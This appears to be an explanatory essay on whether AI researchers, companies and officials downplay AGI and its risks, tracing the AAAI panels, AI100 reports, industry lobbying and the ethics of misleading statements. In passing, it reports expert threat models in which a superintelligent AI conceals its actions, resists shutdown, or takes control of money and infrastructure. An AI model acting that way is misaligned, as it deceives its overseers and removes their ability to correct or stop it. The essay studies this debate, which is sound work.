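# Whether experts and AI companies are justified in downplaying AGI to calm the public

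## What does it mean to downplay AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Some of the richest companies in the world are now trying to build it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model Astra. Yet since at least 2009, some AI researchers, companies and officials have thought that experts should downplay AGI because talking about it frightens people, endangers funding or invites regulation. Others see this as withholding a warning. The dispute is hard to follow or judge because "downplaying AGI" can mean anything from expressing honest doubt to lying.

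### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Definitions of AGI differ, and some people think the term is too vague to be useful, but most definitions share a common core. The government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, though Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. The breadth of a system's abilities is separate from their level. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else, while the first large language models could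 attempt almost any subject but were barely articulate.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of this loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. It would become an explosion if progress kept accelerating with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. AI researchers are divided about whether that will happen, and many reject the idea,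 according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Some experts think such systems could be catastrophic because developers train AI on examples and feedback and cannot fully predict what goals it will acquire. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but a system far more capable than people, with a goal its makers did not intend, might conceal what it was doing and resist shutdown in order to reach that goal. If people had also given it access to money, computers or power grids, they might be unable to regain control. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find that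 implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The paper adds that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

### Five things a speaker may be doing

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports 1,321 researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. Well-known figures differ about as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, at 10–20% and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, below 0.01%.

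So it would not be odd for one researcher, Ruth, to privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and for another, Martin, to put it near zero. Suppose a journalist asks each of them what the public should think about the dangers of AI.

Martin expresses sincere doubt when he says, "There is no realistic chance that AI will wipe us out." A listener who concludes that Martin is not worried has understood him correctly, and would be mistaken only in assuming that he speaks for the whole field.

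Ruth might choose to stress other topics. "There are long-term questions about AI," she says, "but fraud and biased hiring software are hurting people today, and I'd rather talk about those." She may mean every word, but listeners will still infer that the long-term questions are minor, because people usually mention the biggest danger first. They would hardly guess that she sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Emphasis is often innocent. A fraud researcher who answers a journalist's questions about fraud misleads nobody. Nate Soares, who argues for blunt warnings, describes a less clearly innocent case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. While friends were helping to draft SB 1047, a failed California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, Soares advised that the bill should be much more explicit about the threat of extinction. A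 reader who learns only about the safety reports could easily mistake the danger for an ordinary product safety issue.

Ruth might also downplay AGI by avoiding the word. If she says, "AI systems will become more capable, and developers will have to manage the risks," the listener pictures a better chatbot with familiar faults and doesn't realize that Ruth is thinking of machines that match people at nearly everything. But she could also avoid the word and still make her view clear: "Companies are trying to build AI that does nearly everything better than we do, and I think there is a one-in-ten chance that it ends in catastrophe." An executive, meanwhile, can use the word in every speech and still downplay AGI by mentioning only the diseases it will cure. So counting how often people use the word is a poor way to find out who is downplaying AGI.

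If Ruth stays silent about the risk, she does not mention it at all. The journalist asks what AI will change in the next twenty years, and she answers: "Earlier diagnosis of cancer, cheaper software and a good deal of upheaval in office work." The listener assumes the list includes everything major and infers that Ruth knows of nothing worse. Her silence is strategic if she left out catastrophe because of the effect that mentioning it would have, but not if she merely ran out of time, although the listener draws the same wrong conclusion either way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), uses the term "deflection", which covers both changing the subject and keeping quiet. A speaker who deflects accepts that the problem is real but steers away from it.

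Finally, Ruth might say something she believes is false, such as "There is no realistic chance that AI will wipe us out." The listener infers that her private estimate is close to zero, when it is actually 10%.

Only this last answer is a lie in the traditional sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats as standard the definition that to lie is to make a statement you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Leaving something out is not a lie in this sense, because lying requires a statement. Misleading someone with the truth, which philosophers call paltering, is not a lie either. In the Encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but Mary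 went out with him last night. Ruth's remark about fraud is also a palter if she makes it to leave the listener thinking the larger risk is negligible. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* summarises the view of the philosopher Joseph Ellin, who also distinguishes lies from deception and counts both misleading truths and the deliberate withholding of information as deception.

Some people want a wider definition. In the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy and a co-author who signs as Gabe wrote about colleagues concerned with AI safety who had told them they would be "tactical" in public while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe allege that many of these people privately think there is "more than a 10% chance we all die" unless progress towards AGI stops, but do not say so. The essay defines lying to include any hiding of beliefs that predictably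 leads people to believe false things. One reader replied that such hiding is misleading, and perhaps dishonest, but is not what people generally call a lie. The argument over "lies of omission" continued in a follow-up, *On lies and liars*. The narrow definition is more useful for telling Ruth's answers apart, because the wide one could cover her remark about fraud, her silence about catastrophe and her flat denial.

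### Belief and evidence

To downplay AGI is to present it, or its risks, as less likely, further off or less serious than the speaker believes or than the evidence supports. A statement that does only one of these is still downplaying, so a speaker can downplay AGI while saying what they sincerely believe.

A statement can be untruthful but true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, wants to mislead his guards about where his comrade Gris is hiding. He tells them that Gris is in the cemetery, which he believes is false, but Gris is there and the guards arrest him. More often, a statement is truthful but false. Someone who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is truthful even if there are no weapons.

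Martin is in the second position if he adds that no serious researcher worries about extinction. He may well believe this, since perhaps nobody in his department is worried. But at least half of the researchers whose answers Kauk reports put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Sincere doubt may also sometimes come from knowing little about the subject. Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This does not show that they are wrong, since a person can reach a correct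 conclusion without having read the literature, and people who are frightened of AI may not have read it either.

Now suppose Ruth doesn't want to alarm the viewers, so she tells the journalist, "I'd put it at about 5%." That is half her real estimate, but it is also the median in the survey. It is a little above the forecast from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of their estimated chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Ruth chose her answer for its effect on viewers, but it is about as well supported as any single figure could be.

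A company's press officer might say, "Researchers disagree widely about this, and at least half of those in one large survey put the chance at 5% or lower." That is accurate, and the press officer may believe it, but the only reason for saying it may be to keep regulators away. Yampolskiy, following the risk researcher Seth Baum, calls scepticism politicised when it has motives other than greater understanding. Such a motive is a good reason to check a statement carefully, but it does not make the statement false.

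Surveys about AGI show what researchers think, but there are no earlier superintelligences to check their opinions against. Answers that range from 0% to 70% can't help anyone choose between 5% and 10%, but they do count against certainty. Even Martin's original sentence is shaky by that standard. "I see no realistic chance" would have accurately reported his opinion, while "there is no realistic chance" presents as settled something that his colleagues dispute. A researcher who privately says 10% but tells an audience that AI is going to kill them all makes the opposite mistake, claiming more danger than the researcher believes in or the evidence supports.

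### Why outsiders can rarely tell what a speaker believes

Checking whether a speaker believes a statement is much harder than comparing the statement with surveys and experiments, which anyone can do. Martin and Ruth both said, in the same words, that there is no realistic chance that AI will wipe us out, and a viewer at home has only those words to judge by.

An outsider cannot tell from people's financial interests whether they are lying or honestly mistaken, because those interests can explain either equally well. Yampolskiy points out that the careers, funding and stock options of many AI researchers and executives depend on unobstructed development, and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But Sinclair's remark describes a man who is sincerely mistaken in a way that is convenient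 for him.

The reaction to Leahy and Gabe shows how easily people argue over this. They took public support for "responsible scaling policies", under which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their systems become more capable, as a sign that people were hiding a wish to stop AGI altogether. One commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* answered that such policies could reduce the risk to below 5% if a regulator required them and companies implemented them well. Someone who believes this can support the policies without hiding anything. Another commenter complained that people who explained why they disagreed were accused of lying for personal gain. Leahy and Gabe had talked privately with many people and may well have met real cases of concealment, but their readers had not heard those conversations.

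Sometimes there is evidence of what a speaker believes, such as an internal memo, a later admission, or conflicting statements to investors and a parliament. Yampolskiy writes that oil companies rejected public concern about fossil fuels and the climate "despite knowing better", and establishing that requires finding out what the companies knew. A survey can't replace such evidence, because it shows the spread of opinion in a field, not what a particular speaker believes. Speakers may also be unsure what they believe. A researcher who has never had to write down an estimate, and who wavers between 2% and 20% depending on the week's news, can say "I'm not too worried" without knowing whether it is true.

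## Why have AI researchers tried to reassure the public about AGI?

Many of the AI researchers who reassured the public sincerely thought that AGI was remote or harmless. Many also remembered that AI had twice lost much of its funding after its leaders promised too much. There is an unusual amount of evidence about what these researchers believed, because people in the field have argued for decades, partly in print, about how outsiders should see it.

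### The AI winters

The founders of AI made large promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By the early 1970s they could do very little of it. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. He reported in 1973 that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers had promised, and blamed much of the failure on "combinatorial explosion". As a problem gets larger, the number of possibilities a program must search can grow so fast that a method that works on a toy example is useless on a real one. Britain then cut its support for AI research to a handful of universities, and American military funders lost patience at about the same time.

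Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement by following hand-written rules. At a 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that enthusiasm had become excessive and that disappointment would follow. About three years later, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and funding and interest fell again. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. After the second, some researchers preferred to call their work machine learning or informatics, because people had come to associate "artificial intelligence" with unkept promises.

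Researchers who had lived through the AI winters had reason to wince at any talk of machines that surpass people. A warning about superintelligence can sound much like the old boasts, since it also implies that the field is about to succeed. But the winters are a poor argument for keeping quiet about danger, because funders withdrew over AI's poor results, not out of fear of it. Researchers who watched confident forecasts fail twice also have an honest reason to doubt the next one, even if their doubt helps the field's reputation.

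### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI. He and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, chaired the 25-member panel. Its members included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won a desert race for driverless cars; and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who later became well known for dismissing fears of AI, were also members. The panel did not include Nick Bostrom or the other writers who were then arguing that superintelligence could be catastrophic.

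AAAI asked the panel to consider machines that matched or surpassed people, including I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and to prepare a "review and response" to concerns about losing control of AI. Its report was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". So the panel had to find out whether the fears had any basis while also preparing to answer the people who held them, which makes it hard to keep an open mind.

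The members split into three subgroups, talked by email and phone for several months, and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the association with scientists taking responsibility for their work, but denied that AI was in a similar position. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a recent moratorium on research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which its practitioners found somewhat disappointing.

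The subgroup on nearer-term problems, chaired by Milind Tambe, wanted more research on protecting privacy, on passing control smoothly between people and machines, and on machines that could explain their reasoning. Its members also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims over long periods and then acted in secret. They knew of no such malware, but wanted researchers to start working on defences before it appeared. David Waltz's subgroup took up ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and how people will respond to machines that display feelings they do not have.

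David McAllester chaired the subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control", whose members thought that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the outcomes in between. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for a moment of runaway technological change) and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup therefore suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It also wanted to educate people about the benefits of AI and direct their attention to problems researchers could already work on.

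The same subgroup asked for more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish its possible forms, and learn how likely and how dangerous each would be. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI may be uncontrollable, presents the panel as an example of AI risk denial and quotes its scepticism at length, but leaves out these requests. The quotation ends just before the sentence, beginning with "Nevertheless", in which the panel asks for research on unexpected behaviour. Yampolskiy defines deniers as people who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. The panel does not fit that definition, because it wanted defences against intelligent malware.

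Still, if researchers had yet to define an intelligence explosion, let alone study how likely it was, they were in a weak position to tell the public that it was unlikely. People can hold an opinion while wanting research that might overturn it, but the subgroup proposed to share a rationale, and the interim report contains hardly any beyond the remark that progress had been slow.

Someone later emailed McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup that wanted to publicise scientists' comfort, to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that personally "an AI chain reaction in the next few decades should not be dismissed", and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." In a radio interview, Horvitz compared the idea that a virtual receptionist could lead to something that takes over the world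 to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when asked whether the singularity was therefore ridiculous, Horvitz said no, described "a mix of views" and admitted to "mixed feelings myself".

The outreach went badly. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage that includes a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded. The panel's full rationale was still unpublished three years later, when the chairs republished their findings as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). Its abstract stated that the final report had not yet appeared. In a commentary printed with it, the AI researcher Itamar Arel read the panel's view as a reflection of disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a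 historical mistake of epic proportions". He pointed to deep learning, then a niche field and now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, as a promising line of work.

### From the founding of AI100 to the 2015 open letter

Horvitz thought the panel's questions were too large for a single study, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). In its founding memo, *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) was unusually frank about why public anxiety mattered. He proposed studying how anxiety about losing control of machines, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or stop research that could benefit humanity. He also wrote, "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted."

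That sentence could pass for a public relations brief only out of context, because Horvitz went on to suggest that studies could reduce anxiety either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. In the memo, Horvitz explicitly raised the questions of whether such outcomes are possible and how they might arise. Horvitz also worried about delay, which gave him a humane motive for calming the public that had nothing to do with grants. Hospitals were slow to adopt machine learning that could improve care, and Horvitz believed patients were dying unnecessarily as a result. He expected missed opportunities like this to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced about AI.

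In January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico at an AI safety conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technologies that might threaten humanity. The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, which several news organisations treated as a call to protect humanity from machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives a very different account from Selman, who attended the conference and contributed to the letter. In the reporter's paraphrase, the letter was meant to "tamp down the hysteria" and draw attention to near-term problems. Selman's own words were milder, saying that the popular press went for the extreme angle of superintelligence and that researchers were trying to show that one could worry about it but "it's not that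 big of a worry for us".

Selman had technical reasons for thinking so, similar to Lighthill's. A task can be possible in principle and still be out of reach, because its difficulty may grow much faster than the available computing power. Selman doubted, for instance, that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected that the barriers "may actually be fundamental". That forecast now looks wrong. The latest AI100 panel concluded that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). But a forecast that specific is more likely to reflect a real belief than an attempt to manage an image, because someone managing an image would do better to stay vague.

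Other organisers openly cared about image. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, told Popular Science that they had wanted to show that "the AI research community is a community of responsible people", and was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing except superintelligence. Yet the research agenda published with the letter had a section on superintelligence. When Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, Popular Science added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on the subject. Selman's account is good evidence of what he wanted from the letter, but some of the other people behind it wanted research on the danger he hoped to play down.

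### The 2016 AI100 report and Russell's dissent

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published by AI100's first study panel in September 2016, deals mainly with how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, healthcare and policing. The 17 panel members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to in the near future. They went further in their overview, calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional and saying that no "race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible".

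They also warned that approaching AI "primarily with fear and suspicion" would lead to missteps that slowed its development or drove it underground, and that hindered work on making it safe. They gave no evidence for this, so "might" would have been safer than the "will" they used. The technology news site GeekWire relayed the message by advising readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares, at least for the next 15 years.

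The panel was not independent of the one from 2009, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Five of its 17 members, including its chair, Peter Stone, had sat on the earlier panel. So had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the study, including Horvitz.

Many in the field were relieved by the findings. *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a news article that the web company gotcha! reposted, quotes the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who called them a refreshing change from "the so-called experts of doom". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's best-known textbook, agreed with the panel that AI was not an imminent threat but disagreed with the implication that there was no long-term risk. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said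 some AI researchers thought the claim about superhuman robots was too pessimistic about what AI could achieve.

Russell returned to that claim in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. As far as Russell knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and they were now saying so during a period of very rapid progress. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure for cancer. The panel had offered no arguments or evidence, so Russell looked for a motive and suspected tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI. Russell thought it odd to defend AI by predicting that the field would never achieve its goals.

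Russell is right that the sentence needed an argument and had none, but his explanation, tribalism, is much less certain. He offers it as a suspicion, inferred from the missing argument and from how strange the claim seemed. The panel may simply have wanted to dismiss film robots at the start of a document about topics such as transport and health care, and not have chosen its words carefully. "A race of superhuman robots" is also a narrower idea than superintelligence, and the panel did write "probably". Even if tribalism was the cause, the panel need not have been lying, because people who feel that outsiders are attacking their profession often come to believe sincerely that the attackers are wrong.

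### Etzioni, Ng and LeCun

The best-known reassurances have come from individuals. Etzioni, who sat on both panels and ran the Allen Institute for AI at the time, told the press in 2016 that the "fearmongering is not based on any data". In remarks that Russell quotes, Etzioni compared the fear of killer robots to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and complained that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Most of these remarks are about the people who worry and the harm their worry might do, and they give little reason to think that a superintelligent machine would be safe. Etzioni had not always been so dismissive, and Yampolskiy notes that Etzioni was an early leader in AI safety.

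Ng, who has led AI research at Google and at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The comparison implies that the danger, even if real, doesn't need attention yet. Russell disputes this because preparing might take a long time.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that people want to survive, control resources and influence others because evolution built those drives into them, and that engineers have no reason to build them into AI. The standard reply is that the drives would appear anyway as steps towards whatever goal the machine had. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. LeCun answered that engineers talented enough to build such a robot would have to be extremely stupid to leave out the obvious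 safeguards. Russell thinks this badly underestimates how hard it is to specify a goal completely. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the 2016 panel, doubted that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it could fail to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell replied that a machine might understand this perfectly well but have no reason to care unless its goals covered those problems.

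LeCun and Brooks may be wrong, but they made technical arguments that their opponents could try to refute, which is some evidence that they were sincere. The evidence is weaker for LeCun, whose employer stood to gain if people accepted the argument.

### "Keep it Quiet"

Some researchers have objected to discussing AI risk in public. Yampolskiy collected the arguments for dismissing the risk, and most of them concern the machines or the best use of researchers' time, such as the claims that superintelligence is impossible or that safety work cannot begin until there is a superintelligence to experiment on. Yampolskiy classified another argument, "Keep it Quiet", under bias. According to this argument, raising concerns about AI may endanger research funding, bring on government regulation and even cause another AI winter, so it is better not to discuss the risks, or the abilities that advanced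 AI may have, in public. The researchers who make it may also be worried about the field's reputation.

Unlike LeCun's argument, this one gives no reason to think the danger is small. Ruth, the imaginary researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, could accept all of it without changing her estimate. The argument also applies the lesson of the AI winters too broadly, since disappointment caused those collapses, and the worry here is regulation prompted by fear.

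Yampolskiy's "Anti-Media Bias" is more a distaste for press coverage than an argument. Journalists so often illustrate AI risk with scenes from *The Terminator* that researchers may come to associate every mention of the risk with Hollywood pseudoscience, perhaps without noticing. Selman and Krakovna were understandably exasperated with the press. But a researcher who dismisses the careful version of an idea because newspapers print a silly one has made an error of reasoning, even though they sincerely believe the conclusion.

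Yampolskiy also reports a case of private pressure. After he and the writer Federico Pistono published a paper on how someone might deliberately create malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, concerned about how it might affect the future development and funding of AI research. He does not describe them as worried that the paper might give somebody ideas. The story comes from Yampolskiy himself, and he does not name the researchers or say how many wrote or what words they used. His account makes it likely that some influential people wanted less said in order to protect funding, but it is impossible to tell from one anecdote whether they were typical.

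### What the same people say now

The tone of the institutions has changed. AI100 published its third report in November 2026, under a panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. According to AI100, Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel, was by then chair of its standing committee. The 2016 panel wrote that each use of AI required years of specialised research and that no "general purpose" AI existed. Wooldridge now says in Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, that powerful general-purpose tools have become "an everyday reality". Smith lists among the new panel's conclusions that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel has not become alarmist, though, since it also expects that simply adding data and computing power will bring smaller gains than before.

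Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in June 2026 of a "narrowing window to understand AI" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*). This differs sharply from the kite and 747 comparison, but a person can fear that AI is advancing faster than people can understand it and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion.

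Ng and LeCun have changed their positions much less. In 2025 Ng was still calling AGI overhyped. In November 2025 LeCun responded to a report of hackers using AI by accusing people in the industry of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. AAAI is still concerned with how the public sees AI. The March 2025 report of its latest presidential panel, led by Francesca Rossi, has a chapter on "AI perception versus reality", and AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) introduces a discussion of that chapter.

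### How much of it was sincere?

Most of the doubt looks genuine. The researchers who played down catastrophe generally played down utopia too. The 2009 panel was as sceptical of Kurzweil's singularity as of rebellious robots, and Etzioni rejected both "extreme positive hype" and fearmongering in the same sentence. People who only wanted to attract money would not have disputed the utopian predictions, though anyone who remembered the AI winters also had a selfish reason to discourage hype. Horvitz and the AI100 panels changed their tone as AI improved, as honest doubters should. McAllester comes closest to a case of private belief at odds with a public statement, but disclosed the difference to someone who asked.

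Concern for the field's image had more influence on what the groups announced. In 2009 the panel proposed to publicize the "overall comfort of scientists", even though one subgroup's chair did not share it and the president of AAAI had mixed feelings. Anyone who heard that phrase would have assumed that the experts had examined the question and more or less agreed. It would have been franker to say that most of the panel thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, that some did not, and that nobody had yet worked out the reasons in detail. The 2016 panel could have said only that AI posed no imminent threat, which even Russell accepted. It added that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible", a claim about all future technology that its members had not argued for. Judged by the standard of evidence, this was downplaying, even if every member believed it.

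## Why do companies and officials want less talk of AGI?

Companies and officials who want less talk of AGI usually say that it frightens people needlessly, while their critics suspect them of protecting profits. By late 2026, neither explanation fitted the whole industry. Several of the companies building the most advanced AI were warning loudly about its dangers, while their biggest chip supplier and some politicians wanted them to stop.

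### The tobacco strategy

In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether AI companies might use doubts about superintelligence as tobacco companies had used doubts that smoking causes cancer. Baum calls such scepticism politicised and distinguishes it from intellectual scepticism, which aims only at understanding. The two are hard to separate because the same statement can serve both purposes.

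In the 1950s, tobacco companies needed officials and the public to believe that scientists had not settled whether cigarettes were safe, so that regulation would seem premature. They did not need to prove that cigarettes were safe, and it mattered little whether scientists were persuaded. Other industries later used the same strategy over acid rain, global warming and chemicals that damage the nervous system. The oil company ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns professed doubt.

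Baum thought AI companies might spread doubt about superintelligence if it became very profitable and regulation threatened the profits, since companies had generally not used this strategy when no money was at stake. Pressure from shareholders would make it more likely, as would the dislike of regulation that one survey found among technology entrepreneurs. He also expected the strategy to work unusually well. The doubt could last for decades because nobody can study a superintelligence that does not exist. Many of the people who know most about AI also work for the companies building it, which Baum compared to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

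In 2018 little of this had happened. According to *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the analysis, some researchers seemed to profess doubt to protect their field, but there were only hints that companies were doing the same. Nobody was running advertisements against the idea of superintelligence, and only two of the 45 AGI projects in another survey dismissed concerns about risk. Baum's examples of corporate doubt were remarks by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He also pointed out that a company could instead try to avoid regulation by expressing concern to appear responsible, much as polluters do with "greenwashing".

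### Profits, lobbying and advertising

Investors already have a lot of money at stake in AI. Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, is the most valuable company in the world (Hong, 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*). In October 2026 investors were discussing a value of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. That was about 42 times its revenue, according to a senator's letter described in *Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026). Investors pay such a price only if they expect enormous growth, so a law that slowed it could cost them a great deal.

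Such a law, or something close to it, was under discussion in 2026. In May the White House's cyber office drafted a plan for a compulsory 60-day government review of the most advanced models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked any model whose risks it judged unacceptable. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, say that executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected and that the government then made the scheme voluntary and narrowed it. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly took their own worries to President Trump, and a testing period then shrank from 90 days to 30. The senators were relying on press reports, according to *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

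If the senators are right, the companies lobbied against a rule, as companies in most industries do, and they may have had sensible objections to that draft. They followed the tobacco strategy only if they also presented the risks as more doubtful than they believed them to be, and the senators' account doesn't cover what the executives said about the danger.

The industry also advertises heavily, but to sell its products. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). In some of them, AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. Viewers may conclude that AI is tame, but car advertisements also leave out crashes, and people don't see that as an attack on road safety research.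 Political spending is harder to interpret. Senator Chris Murphy wants his fellow Democrats to make an election issue of the AI industry's political money, but companies can donate because of data centres or state laws without having any view about AGI.

So most of Baum's conditions now hold, but there is little sign of an organised campaign of doubt like the tobacco industry's. Company leaders' statements about AGI are much less uniform than such a campaign would require.

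### What company leaders have said

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." That summer he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes this as part of a general retreat from the word. The two remarks are consistent, since Altman could be confident about how to build AGI and still dislike the term. But people who remembered the first remark could easily have taken the second to mean that AGI was further off than he had thought.

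Altman had several possible reasons for the change. OpenAI had released its GPT-5 model in early August, disappointing people who had expected a breakthrough. "AGI" also had a legal meaning for the company. Its agreement with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, would restrict Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft was reportedly trying to remove the clause.

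Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute suspected a different motive. He told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation, and compared him to a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. He also said it was "smarter" for companies to discuss AGI privately with investors. Tegmark was guessing at Altman's motive, and Altman may simply have meant what he said, since plenty of researchers with nothing to sell also find the term vague. If OpenAI hoped to keep AGI out of the news, it had given up by September 2026, when it suggested that AGI might already have arrived.

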